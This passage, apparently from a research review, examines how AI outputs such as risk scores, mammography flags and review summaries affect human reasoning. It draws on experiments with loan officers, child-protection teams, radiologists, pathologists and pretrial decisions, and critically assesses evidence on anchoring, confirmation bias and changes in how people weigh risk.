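A reward that leaves people's effort unchanged therefore proves very little, since it may have been too small. If effort rises and the error remains, lack of motivation is probably not the main cause. That still doesn't show that an AI changed anyone's reasoning. The students also misread medical test results under high stakes, even though nobody had given them a misleading answer, and they may not have known how to solve the problem. The anchoring result is stronger evidence of changed reasoning, because the number each student saw was chosen at random and it moved their estimates. Even so, given the study's margin of error,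 the high bonus could have reduced the anchor's effect by up to roughly a third.

An experiment on AI should offer the same reward to people with and without the output, and check that the reward makes both groups work harder. If both do but only the group without the output improves, the output is somehow keeping extra effort from helping the other group. Even then, people with an AI may have less to gain from extra thought because the AI is often right.

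### Anchoring as a way to save effort

A more serious objection is that the distinction between saved effort and changed reasoning may be mistaken. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that people are anchored because thinking takes time and they sensibly stop before they have finished. If so, the officer who read the whole file and still moved towards the AI's 50% was also saving effort, in steps too small for her to notice.

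Their model describes how someone estimates an unknown number:

1. She starts at the anchor. She also has a rough sense, from what she knows, of how plausible different values are.
2. She considers a small change, up or down at random.
3. If the new value is more plausible than the current one, she adopts it. If it is less plausible, she adopts it with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the current value.
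4. She repeats the second and third steps a certain number of times, then reports the value she has reached.

With enough repetitions, the starting point stops mattering. But each one takes time, and the early ones do most of the good. After *t* repetitions, the average remaining bias is no greater than

(anchor − correct value) × *r*ᵗ

where *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much of the bias survives each repetition. The best number of repetitions is the one that minimises the expected cost of error plus the cost of time. In simulations, this was usually far too few to remove the bias.

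Suppose the screen shows 50%, the correct figure is 30%, *r* is 0.8, and the formula gives the exact bias. The officer's first adjustment removes 4 of the 20 points of bias, her fifth removes 1.6, and her sixth would remove 1.3. If an adjustment is worth the effort to her only when it removes at least 1.5 points, she should stop after five, at about 36.6%. That is above the bank's 35% cutoff, so she rejects the applicant. If errors mattered three times as much to her, she should make ten adjustments, reach about 32.1%, and approve the loan.

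Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested the model in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* by asking people who had seen ten earlier departure times to predict when a passenger would board a bus. In the second experiment, before each prediction, they asked participants whether the passenger would leave before or after a particular time, which served as the anchor. The analysis included 43 people. The table shows how much of the distance from the anchor to the correct answer their predictions covered.

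| | No penalty for errors | Penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Time is free | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Each second costs points | 24.5% | 32.0% |

People adjusted more when errors were costly and less when time was, as the model predicts.

The model doesn't always predict that a larger reward will reduce anchoring. Enke and colleagues assume that it does when they say that their result, which involved a hundredfold increase in the reward, rejects the model. But when someone knows very little about a quantity, values on either side of the anchor seem about equally plausible, so extra adjustments go back and forth. For one earlier experiment with anchors supplied by the researchers, Lieder and colleagues simulated adjustments of 44.1% with payment for accuracy and 44.5% without it. Students guessing how long light takes to reach Jupiter probably knew very little too, whereas people making predictions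 about bus passengers had ten examples to go on. This defence is reasonable, but it means that a reward's failure to reduce anchoring counts against the model only if researchers also measure what people know.

Other evidence is mixed. Lieder and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to remember eight letters adjusted less from anchors they had thought of themselves (72% of the distance, compared with 101% without the letters). But *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that waking people at night did not make them more prone to anchoring, although its starting premise was that adjustment takes mental effort. Under a rival theory, comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. Lieder and colleagues accept that this may happen alongside adjustment.

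### What remains of the distinction

If the model is right, saved effort and changed reasoning can occur together. Limited effort can explain why the officer stops too soon, while the AI's output explains why she stops near 50%. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* illustrates this with a related model. Simulated learners who start from their own previous belief and think too little repeat that belief. When someone else supplies the starting point, thinking too little pulls them towards that number.

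The model also covers only numerical estimates. It does not explain why an officer would lower her cutoff while her estimate stayed the same, or why she would open different documents.

The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, but a better question is which work the person left undone. An officer who never opened the file may respond to a bonus or a quicker way of checking. One who read it but adjusted too little might benefit from more time, which *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested as a remedy for anchoring on AI output. Neither remedy would help much if she didn't know whether the score was too high or too low. Lieder and colleagues describe experiments in which rewards worked better once people knew the direction of the error. The bank could tell her, for instance, that its model tends to overstate the risk for newly self-employed people. It could also have her record her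 own estimate before showing her the score, so she starts from her own 30% instead of the model's 50%.

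## How AI output changes what people look for and discuss

An AI's output can change where a loan officer looks for evidence, and so what she knows when she estimates the risk of default. Suppose a model shows her a 50% chance of default, calculated from the applicant's credit history. She might reject the application without opening the file. She might check the bank statements for missed payments, find two, and stop. Or she might reason that the model has already accounted for the credit history, and phone the applicant's employer to ask whether the job is secure.

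Rejecting the application unread saves the officer effort but denies the applicant a proper review. Looking only for missed payments is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for a view one already holds. A designer would hope that the officer makes the phone call, because she then spends her time on information the model doesn't have.

### A trial with child-protection teams

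The best evidence that a score can lead people to look beyond it comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report a 17-month trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers there meet on weekday mornings to review new reports of suspected abuse or neglect. For each report, they have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to the family, and they send one about 30% of the time.

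The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. That risk was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Most of the score's predictive power came from the family's past contact with child protection, which workers could look up. The score did not use the new allegation. Workers knew this, and their training used examples to show why they should not decide by the score alone.

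The trial covered 4,681 children and randomized, by household, whether the tool would show the team a score. After someone read the allegation aloud, a team member opened the tool, and then the team discussed the case. Using the tool was optional, but teams wrote down a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through hospital records from the whole state. Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer later admissions for injury, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the tool did nothing, chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. The researchers' preferred measure, an index of six kinds of hospital visit that often accompany maltreatment, was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). They had registered the six components in advance but not the index.

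Teams seem to have achieved this by choosing differently among children with similar scores, rather than by following the score. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of the high-scoring children. With or without the tool, a child's score had almost no relationship to whether the team sent an investigator. Among the children who scored 20 and whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had no score, and 0.1 above when they had one (p = 0.070). Investigators, who did not normally see the scores, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6% without it.

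Low scores may have mattered too. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had just over 20, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

### What changed in the discussions

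The score improved decisions that did not follow it. Grimon and Mills suggest this happened because the score spared teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. Discussions did not get significantly shorter, so if teams saved time on the history, they spent it on something else.

To test this idea, the researchers analysed the notes that teams typed as they talked. They first used software to sort notes from about 11,000 reports into 131 topics, and checked whether they could use the topics to tell which teams had seen a score. The discussions differed slightly. Given one discussion with a score and one without, this method would correctly pick the one with a score about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

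When the tool was available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points (p = 0.059), and the share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose by 4.3 points (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills interpret this as a shift towards information that complements the score.

The word counts only weakly support that reading. The tool's screen showed a separate score for each child in the report, so a note-taker who recorded one score for the "older child" and another for the "younger child" would have raised the first count even if nobody had thought harder about the family. The list of time words also included "history", "previous" and abbreviations for past child-welfare records. The score summarised that same information, so a team that wrote more about a family's past was not necessarily looking beyond the model.

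Some indirect evidence supports the idea that teams used the score to direct their questions. In the half of cases where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", the tool reduced the harm index by about 0.1 standard deviations. In the rest it made almost no difference. This fits the idea because a clear case leaves little to ask about. But it would also fit almost any other way in which extra information might help, because hard cases have the most room for improvement.

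The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that access to the score helped children and that teams made better choices about whom to visit. It is much weaker evidence about how access helped children. The trial randomized who saw a score but not what teams discussed, so it can't show whether the change in discussion caused the fall in injuries. Grimon and Mills call this part of their evidence suggestive. They also accept that seeing any score, high or low, might have reminded teams to think about family history.

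### Transcripts from another county

Meeting notes leave out most of what people say, but *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The county had just introduced a similar tool from the same developers, also with a scale from 1 to 20. The transcripts cover 207 reports, and teams had access to a score for only some of them.

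When a score matched what the team already thought, workers noted this and moved on. One said a low score "sounds about right". They found mid-range scores of little use, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score surprised them, they usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering their decision. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events, exaggerated the importance of parents' drinking, or lacked knowledge of the family's circumstances.

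Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, which involved alleged sexual abuse, the team had closed the report because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one worker uneasy, and the team contacted the colleagues handling that case to propose a joint investigation.

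The researchers saw no instance of a worker questioning a score that agreed with the team. This looks like confirmation bias, though many of the workers' complaints were sound. The model's inputs did not include the new allegation, so a worker who knew that a child had just been hurt was right to discount a low score. But the same gap is a reason to doubt a low score that agrees with a decision to close the case, because the score mainly reflects the family's lack of history, which the team had already looked up.

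When an AI's output is based on evidence a person has already seen, treating its agreement as fresh support counts that evidence twice. Suppose 10% of a bank's applicants default, and missed payments triple the odds of default. An officer who has seen the missed payments should put the risk at 25%. If she then sees a high risk score based on the same missed payments and triples the odds again, she will arrive at 50%.

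### Why the two studies might differ

The most obvious difference between the two counties is when teams saw the score. Teams in Grimon and Mills's trial saw it before they talked, while teams in Douglas County were instructed to reach an initial assessment before opening it. By then they had finished looking into the case, so the score could only support their decision or overturn it. Seeing the score earlier can change what a team discusses before it decides, and counting reversed decisions would miss that effect.

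Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether scores predicted decisions and found no significant association (p = 0.72), which they took as confirmation that scores rarely made teams reconsider. But Grimon and Mills also found almost no association, in a trial where children did better when teams had the tool. We would expect a lack of association if teams ignored the score, but it might also occur if they used the score to ask better questions.

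The Douglas County study may also have been too small to detect a benefit. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool kept about 20 children out of the worst 1% for harm. If about half of the 4,681 children had teams with access to the tool, that is fewer than one in a hundred of those children. A few changed decisions could account for that, and the study's 207 reports, only some of which had scores, would probably include few of them.

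The workers differed in experience as well. The Douglas County recordings date from soon after the county adopted the tool, and some workers admitted they hadn't read the training materials. Many wrongly assumed the tool used parents' criminal records. In the other county, supervisors could still correctly explain at the end of the trial that the score only summarised history.

The tool may also help less than Grimon and Mills's estimates suggest, because several of those estimates only just reach, or just miss, the usual standard for statistical significance. Timing still seems the most plausible explanation for the contrast, but neither study varied it. A trial could test this by showing the score to some teams before they talk and to others afterwards, and recording every discussion.

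### Where radiologists look

A camera can record where radiologists look, so researchers don't have to infer their attention from words. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) describes an experiment in which 12 Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, half from women with breast cancer. They read the scans first without AI, then with it at least seven weeks later. The AI rated each scan's risk as soon as the scan opened, and marked suspicious areas if the radiologist clicked a button.

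With the AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%) and spent longer looking at the areas that contained cancer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). Their average reading time hardly changed, but they spent five seconds less on scans that the AI rated as low risk and about ten seconds more on those it rated as medium to high.

In Gommers's study, the radiologists were more accurate with the AI. The chance that they would rate a randomly chosen scan with cancer as more suspicious than one without rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The AI alone scored 0.99 on this measure and put none of the cancers in its low-risk group, so the radiologists lost little by searching less widely. They might have lost more with a less accurate model.

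A study of chest X-rays had a different result. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 images with and without boxes around possible tumours. The researchers had prepared the boxes themselves to imitate an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the box was correct, the radiologists first looked at the tumour 1.3 seconds sooner, but they took 4.9 seconds longer to read the image and looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding fast and verifying thoroughly, and suggest that the effect of AI prompts depends on the type of image.

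The order of the sessions, rather than the AI, may explain how widely people searched. Gommers's radiologists always read without AI first, whereas Matsumoto and colleagues' always read with the boxes first. Both groups searched more widely in the earlier session, perhaps because they were less thorough with images they had read before. If so, neither result is much evidence of how AI affects the breadth of a search. The extra time on the tumour is more convincing, because it appeared with AI in both experiments despite the opposite order.

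### When the AI misses something

A narrower search becomes dangerous when the AI overlooks a cancer. In a second experiment, Gommers chose 150 mammograms that included an unusual number of AI mistakes, and nine radiologists read them all three times, in varying order. On the 102 scans that the AI rated well, its help raised their accuracy from 0.90 to 0.97. On the 48 that it rated badly, accuracy fell from 0.38 to between 0.21 and 0.23. (A figure below 0.5 means that they found the healthy scans more suspicious than the cancers, so these scans were misleading even without AI.)

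This experiment also varied whether the AI's marks appeared immediately or only when the radiologist asked for them. Accuracy was practically the same, at 0.83 in both conditions. But the AI's overall rating of the scan appeared at once in both, so the radiologists knew roughly what the AI had found before they could start searching. The result therefore doesn't settle whether showing the score later made the difference in Douglas County.

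In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

The readers did better, however, on 14 healthy scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, and the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The AI scored each of its marks out of 100, and a low score may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy scan with three marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. Together, the two changes suggest that readers became more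 reluctant to call women back when they used AI, which would make them miss more cancers even if they searched as carefully as before.

The eye-tracking data do show slightly less searching. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Over a 30-second reading, that is about one fewer. It is hard to believe that one fewer glance explains a fall of 32 percentage points in detection, unless it was usually the glance that would have landed on the tumour. (Individual glances also became a little shorter, but Taib and colleagues' conference abstract reports this for the false alarms, and AuntMinnie's account of the later journal article reports it for the missed cancers.)

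Gommers's first experiment recorded whether the radiologists had looked at the cancers they missed. They never looked at the tumour in about 13% of misses without AI and about 9% with it. In most misses, both without AI (57%) and with it (71%), they looked at the tumour for more than a second and still decided not to call the woman back. The differences between reading with and without AI could easily be due to chance.

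## How an AI estimate pulls a person's own estimate

Suppose a loan officer reads an application and estimates a 30% risk of default, then sees the AI model's estimate of 50% and settles on 40%. This looks like anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists it among the most widely replicated findings about human decisions.

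Anchoring is easiest to recognise when the number is irrelevant, because people shouldn't move towards it at all. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts a 2006 study in which experienced legal professionals threw two dice before choosing a sentence, and their sentences moved towards the total. A credit model's estimate, however, contains information about the applicant, so a loan officer may be right to move towards it, but it is hard to know how far.

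### Measuring the pull

For the officer, the weight of advice is:

(final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate) = (40 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30) = 0.5

Going halfway works well when two equally accurate estimates have unrelated errors, because some of the errors cancel out. If the true risk is 42%, she was 12 points too low and the model was 8 points too high, but their average is only 2 points off. Over many applications, two estimates that are each typically off by 10 points have an average that is typically off by about 7. When one of the two is more accurate, it deserves more weight:

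best weight on the advice = (her typical error)² ÷ [(her typical error)² + (the model's typical error)²]

If she is typically off by 10 points and the model by 5, the best weight on the model's estimate is 0.8, but it drops to 0.2 if the model is typically off by 20. Averaging helps less when she and the model rely on the same credit history, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Most people move less than halfway toward the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.48 when the description of the adviser suggested good advice and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. Advice from AI seems to carry a similar weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the weight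 was 0.38 and 0.41 for two AI advisers and 0.44 for a human expert.

People can also adjust how much weight they give advice as they learn how good it is. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display. After each estimate, participants usually saw a computer's recommendation, answered again, and then learned the true figure. They gave accurate recommendations a weight of 0.57. The weight fell to 0.32 when the researchers made the recommendations much less accurate, and recovered only to 0.46 when they restored the accuracy.

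Judging by the average errors, the best weights would have been roughly 0.95 for the accurate recommendations and 0.3 for the inaccurate ones. Participants therefore gave the inaccurate recommendations about the right weight and the accurate ones far too little. The inaccurate recommendations were off by 5.0 points on average, and participants' first answers were off by 2.9. After seeing these recommendations, participants still improved slightly, with second answers off by 2.75 points. Advice can help even when the adviser is less accurate than the person taking it, although answering twice may explain some of this small gain.

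### When a pull is a bias

For yes-or-no questions, researchers can compare the change in a person's confidence with the change that the evidence justifies. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged whether someone was over 21 from an image and an AI's recommendation. The AI answered "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not. An answer of "over 21" should multiply the odds that the person is over 21 by 2.75 (82.5 ÷ 30), so a participant who started at 50% should move to about 73%.

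*Deciding Fast and Slow* models anchoring by raising this multiplier to a power greater than one. With a power of 2, the same participant would end up 88% sure. If the power were below one, she would adjust her estimate too little, which *Learning from an Unknown DGP* calls "automation neglect". The calculation assumes that the AI's answer adds to what she had already noticed in the image.

Neither measure shows whether someone moved toward the AI's estimate because she believed it or to save effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to correct any errors they flagged accepted more wrong figures, presumably to avoid the extra work.

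Asking people for their own estimate before they see the AI's may also weaken the pull that researchers want to measure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analysed an experiment in clinical imaging and found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they had answered before seeing its recommendation.

### An experiment with pathologists

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for anchoring among 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

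The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that did very well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. But some individual judgements got worse. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave an estimate on the wrong side, as the AI's was. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone gave an estimate on the right side, as the AI's was.

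The 7% is lower than the chance that an expert who starts out right will give in to bad advice, because the 560 judgements include those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The 25% cutoff is also a crude test of harm, since a change from 26% to 24% can count as a reversal but a change from 90% to 50% can't.

To measure the pull over the whole scale, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the estimates:

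estimate with AI = constant + *a* × first estimate + *b* × AI's estimate

| | Weight on the expert's first estimate (*a*) | Weight on the AI's estimate (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

If the loan officer used these weights and the constant were zero, she would estimate 37.6% with plenty of time and 39% in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI's estimates anchored the experts and that time pressure strengthened the anchoring.

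### Would the estimates have moved anyway?

Every expert judged the images first alone and then with the AI, and nobody judged them a second time without the AI. This is a serious gap because people rarely give the same number when they judge an image again two weeks later.

Suppose an expert's first estimate is 30%, the true figure is 45%, and the AI's estimate is 50%. Two weeks later, with the AI switched off, she estimates again and says 40%. She has moved half of the way from her first estimate to the AI's, so her weight of advice is 0.5, even though she never saw the AI's estimate. Second estimates tend to be close to the truth, and so do an accurate AI's estimates, so her second estimate will often be closer to the AI's than her first was.

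This effect could be large. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the errors in the expert's two estimates and the AI's estimate are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even if the experts never saw the AI's output, Rosbach and colleagues' model would give a weight of 0.42 to both the first estimate and the AI's. They found almost exactly that weight for the AI's estimate without the countdown.

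The example exaggerates the problem somewhat, because real experts probably repeat some of their mistakes when they see the same image again. That would raise the weight on their own first estimate and lower the weight on the AI's, which would fit the 0.57 that Rosbach and colleagues found. The AI may still have had some real influence, but the 0.41 isn't a reliable measure of it.

The result for time pressure has the same weakness. The experts' first estimates were about 13% less accurate with the countdown, so they predict the experts' later estimates less well. If the standard deviation of the first error in the example rises from 15 to 17 points, the weights become 0.36 and 0.47, even though the AI again has no influence. This resembles the shift in the table, assuming that the countdown applied to the same images in both rounds.

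Rosbach and colleagues also separated the cases by whether the AI's estimate or the expert's first estimate was closer to the truth. The weight on the AI was 0.74 when the AI was closer and 0.30 when it was further away. They interpret the 0.30 as a sign that experts could not fully disregard poor advice. But an unaided second look would also tend to favour whichever number was closer to the truth. Some of the 38 harmful reversals may have happened without the AI, especially when the first estimate was just on the correct side of 25%.

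The experts' accuracy improved, and the AI probably had some influence on their answers, but the experiment can't separate that influence from the effect of looking again. Love and colleagues checked for this by asking for a second answer without a recommendation on a fifth of their trials. Another solution would be to randomly assign experts different AI estimates for the same image. Any systematic difference between their answers would then have to come from the AI.

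### Reading the summary first

AI output can also pull opinions that don't start out as numbers. Amazon, for example, shows shoppers an AI-written summary of a product's customer reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such summaries by asking 278 American adults to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash.

Participants first read the product's description. They then read an AI summary and four customer reviews, with the summary first in one version of the experiment and the reviews first in the other. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers wrote positive and negative versions of each summary that covered the same features, and paired them with positive or negative reviews, so the summary and reviews sometimes contradicted each other.

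An AI summary shown before the reviews moved people's attitude to the product by about 0.9 points in the summary's direction, averaged over the positive and negative versions. A summary shown after the reviews moved it by about 0.4 points. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on the first source they see, and that reviews, unlike AI summaries, can displace an anchor.

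The second half of that conclusion is too strong, since summaries still had some effect when they came last. The difference between the sources may also be partly reasonable, because someone who has just read the reviews learns little from a summary of them, while someone who has read only the summary can still learn a good deal from customers' own accounts. Either way, a bank that puts an AI summary at the top of each loan file is putting it where it is likely to have the most influence.

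Participants also seemed to underestimate the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews only 15.6% of the time, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 28% of cases. Wang and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and helpfulness is not quite the same as influence. A shopper might form her opinion from the summary and then find the reviews more helpful because they confirm it in detail. The rating scale also favours whichever source comes first, because a rating already at five can't rise when the second source agrees. Asking people how much each source had changed their minds would be a more direct test.

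### Giving people more time

If people are anchored because they stop adjusting too soon, more time should reduce the anchoring. *Deciding Fast and Slow* was an early test of this idea with AI. In its first experiment, 47 people recruited online predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. For 8 of the 36 students, the researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction.

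Participants disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. They disagreed with the AI's other predictions only about 10% of the time in both cases, so the extra time didn't simply make them more contrary. Still, it may have worked by letting people read all ten facts and form their own view, rather than by helping them adjust away from the AI's.

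The second experiment, with 479 people, included a group without AI, which makes the pull easier to see. One group had 25 seconds for each student the AI was unsure about and 10 seconds for each of the others. The table shows how often people were right when the AI was both unsure and wrong.

| Group | Correct |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds for every student | 36.4% |
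| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds when it was unsure | 37.5% |
| The same, and told whether the AI's confidence was high or low | 43.8% |

The first and fourth groups had the same amount of time for these students, so the 24-point difference between them must come from the AI. The difference isn't necessarily all bias, because the researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, which gave them a good reason to follow it. In fact, it was right about only 60% of the students in the test.

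Extra time alone made almost no difference. People did better when they also knew the AI was unsure, but still much worse than the group without AI. No group learned the AI's confidence without also getting extra time, so the experiment can't show whether the time contributed to the improvement.

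## How a prediction changes the weight given to competing aims

A loan officer who knows an applicant's exact risk of default still has to decide how much risk is worth taking. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial has a harder choice. The court wants defendants to return for trial and commit no crimes in the meantime, but they haven't been convicted, and they may lose a job or a home while in jail. Even with a perfect prediction, the judge would still have to decide how much of a defendant's liberty to take away for a given reduction in risk.

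A better prediction can lead to a worse decision if it also changes how people weigh risk. Suppose a government programme lends money to poor homeowners for repairs and is meant to approve anyone whose risk of default is below 40%. An officer working alone puts an applicant's risk at 35%, when it is really 25%, and approves the loan. With a model's help, she correctly estimates the risk at 25%. But seeing a risk score on every file has made her more cautious, and she now rejects anyone above 20%, including this applicant, whom the programme is meant to help.

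### Separating the estimate from the decision

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a prediction changes the weight people give to competing aims. They divide a decision into two stages. A person first estimates the risk from the facts of the case, then combines this estimate, which they call perceived risk, with her other aims. Green and Chen suspected that a risk score affects both the estimate and how people use it. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that it affects only the estimate.

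Comparing decisions made with and without a risk score can't show whether the score changed how risky people thought a defendant was or how much weight they gave to risk. Green and Chen cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. A score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. Either kind of change could explain these results.

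To tell these apart, researchers need to know the perceived risk behind each decision. But asking someone to estimate risk prompts her to think about it, as a score might. Green and Chen therefore had some people estimate risks and others make decisions. They recruited 2,140 Americans online, none of them chosen for legal or lending experience, and assigned about half to pretrial detention and half to government loans for home improvements. Within each setting, they randomly assigned people to estimate or decide, and to see a score or not. A quarter estimated risk in 40 cases each, and the rest made decisions in 30 cases each.

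The cases came from the records of 300 real defendants and 300 real borrowers. The scores were percentages in steps of ten, and they came without any recommendation. For each decision, Green and Chen took perceived risk to be the average estimate that other participants had given for the same case, either with the score or without it. They then fitted this model:

log odds of detention or rejection = *a* + *b* × perceived risk + *c* × score shown + *d* × (perceived risk × score shown)

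"Score shown" is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for the others. If the score affects only people's estimates of risk, *c* and *d* should both be zero, because people with the same perceived risk will make the same decisions. A positive *c* means people who saw the score are more cautious even when they perceive no risk, and a positive *d* means their decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk.

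### What people did with a score

The scores made estimates more accurate in both settings, but decisions changed in different ways. The table shows the model's results for cases with the same perceived risk.

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
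| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In the pretrial setting, seeing a score made people more sensitive to differences in risk. Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 2.39 with the score and by 1.82 without it. In the loans setting, the score made people more cautious at every level of risk, roughly doubling the odds of rejection, but it didn't significantly change their sensitivity to differences in risk.

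Green and Chen report that these shifts increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percentage points and reduced government aid by 8.3 percentage points in simulations with more than 4,000 defendants and a similar number of loan applicants. The simulations compare what happens when seeing a score changes only people's estimates with what happens when it also changes how they turn those estimates into decisions, as it seemed to do in the experiment.

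Detention rates were lower in the second version than in the first, by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, who had higher perceived risk on average. The gap between the two groups' rates therefore grew from 5.6 points to 7.5.

For loans, the rejection rate was 14.9% in the first version and 23.2% in the second. It was 22.2% without any score, so introducing the score raised rejections by only one point overall. Most of the 8.3-point difference between the two versions comes from additional approvals that the lower, more accurate estimates should have produced but didn't.

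### Did people weigh risk differently?

The pretrial result has a simpler explanation. Green and Chen didn't know how risky each decision-maker thought a defendant was, so they used the average of about 18 other people's estimates. Those estimates typically had a standard deviation of 22 points.

Suppose everyone uses the same fixed cutoff and detains any defendant whose risk they estimate at above 45%. If their estimates for one defendant average 60% and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 22 points, about 75% of people will detain him. Now everyone sees the same risk score and moves their estimate towards it, which makes the estimates more alike. If the average stays at 60% but the standard deviation falls to 15 points, 84% will detain him. For a defendant whose estimates average 30%, the same fall in standard deviation reduces the share who detain him from 25% to 16%. These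 changes resemble the ones in the table, although nobody in the example has started to care more about risk.

If everyone moved a third of the way towards the score, the standard deviation of their risk estimates would fall by a third. That is a smaller shift than the average in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, where people moved 39% of the way towards the advice they received. Green and Chen's results imply that the typical cutoff, the perceived risk at which a participant was equally likely to detain or release someone, hardly moved. It was about 46% without the score and 45% with it.

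The example probably overstates the effect, because Green and Chen's regression already accounts for participants who are harsher than others in every case. They also report a single figure for the spread of estimates across people with and without the score. Comparing the spread in the two groups would show whether the score made estimates more alike.

Green and Chen consider a related possibility, that the score made people more confident in their estimates. They reply that participants didn't report more confidence, and that the effect on defendants would be the same anyway, since risk would still count for more in deciding who goes to jail. But people can agree more without feeling more confident. The reason for the change would also matter to a court, which might welcome judges who treat similar defendants more alike but not judges who care less about liberty.

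Greater agreement can't explain the loans result. With the score, 97% of risk estimates were below 46%, a range in which most people approved the loan. At the same perceived risk, people rejected about twice as many applicants with the score as without it, although fewer unusually high estimates should have led to fewer rejections in that range.

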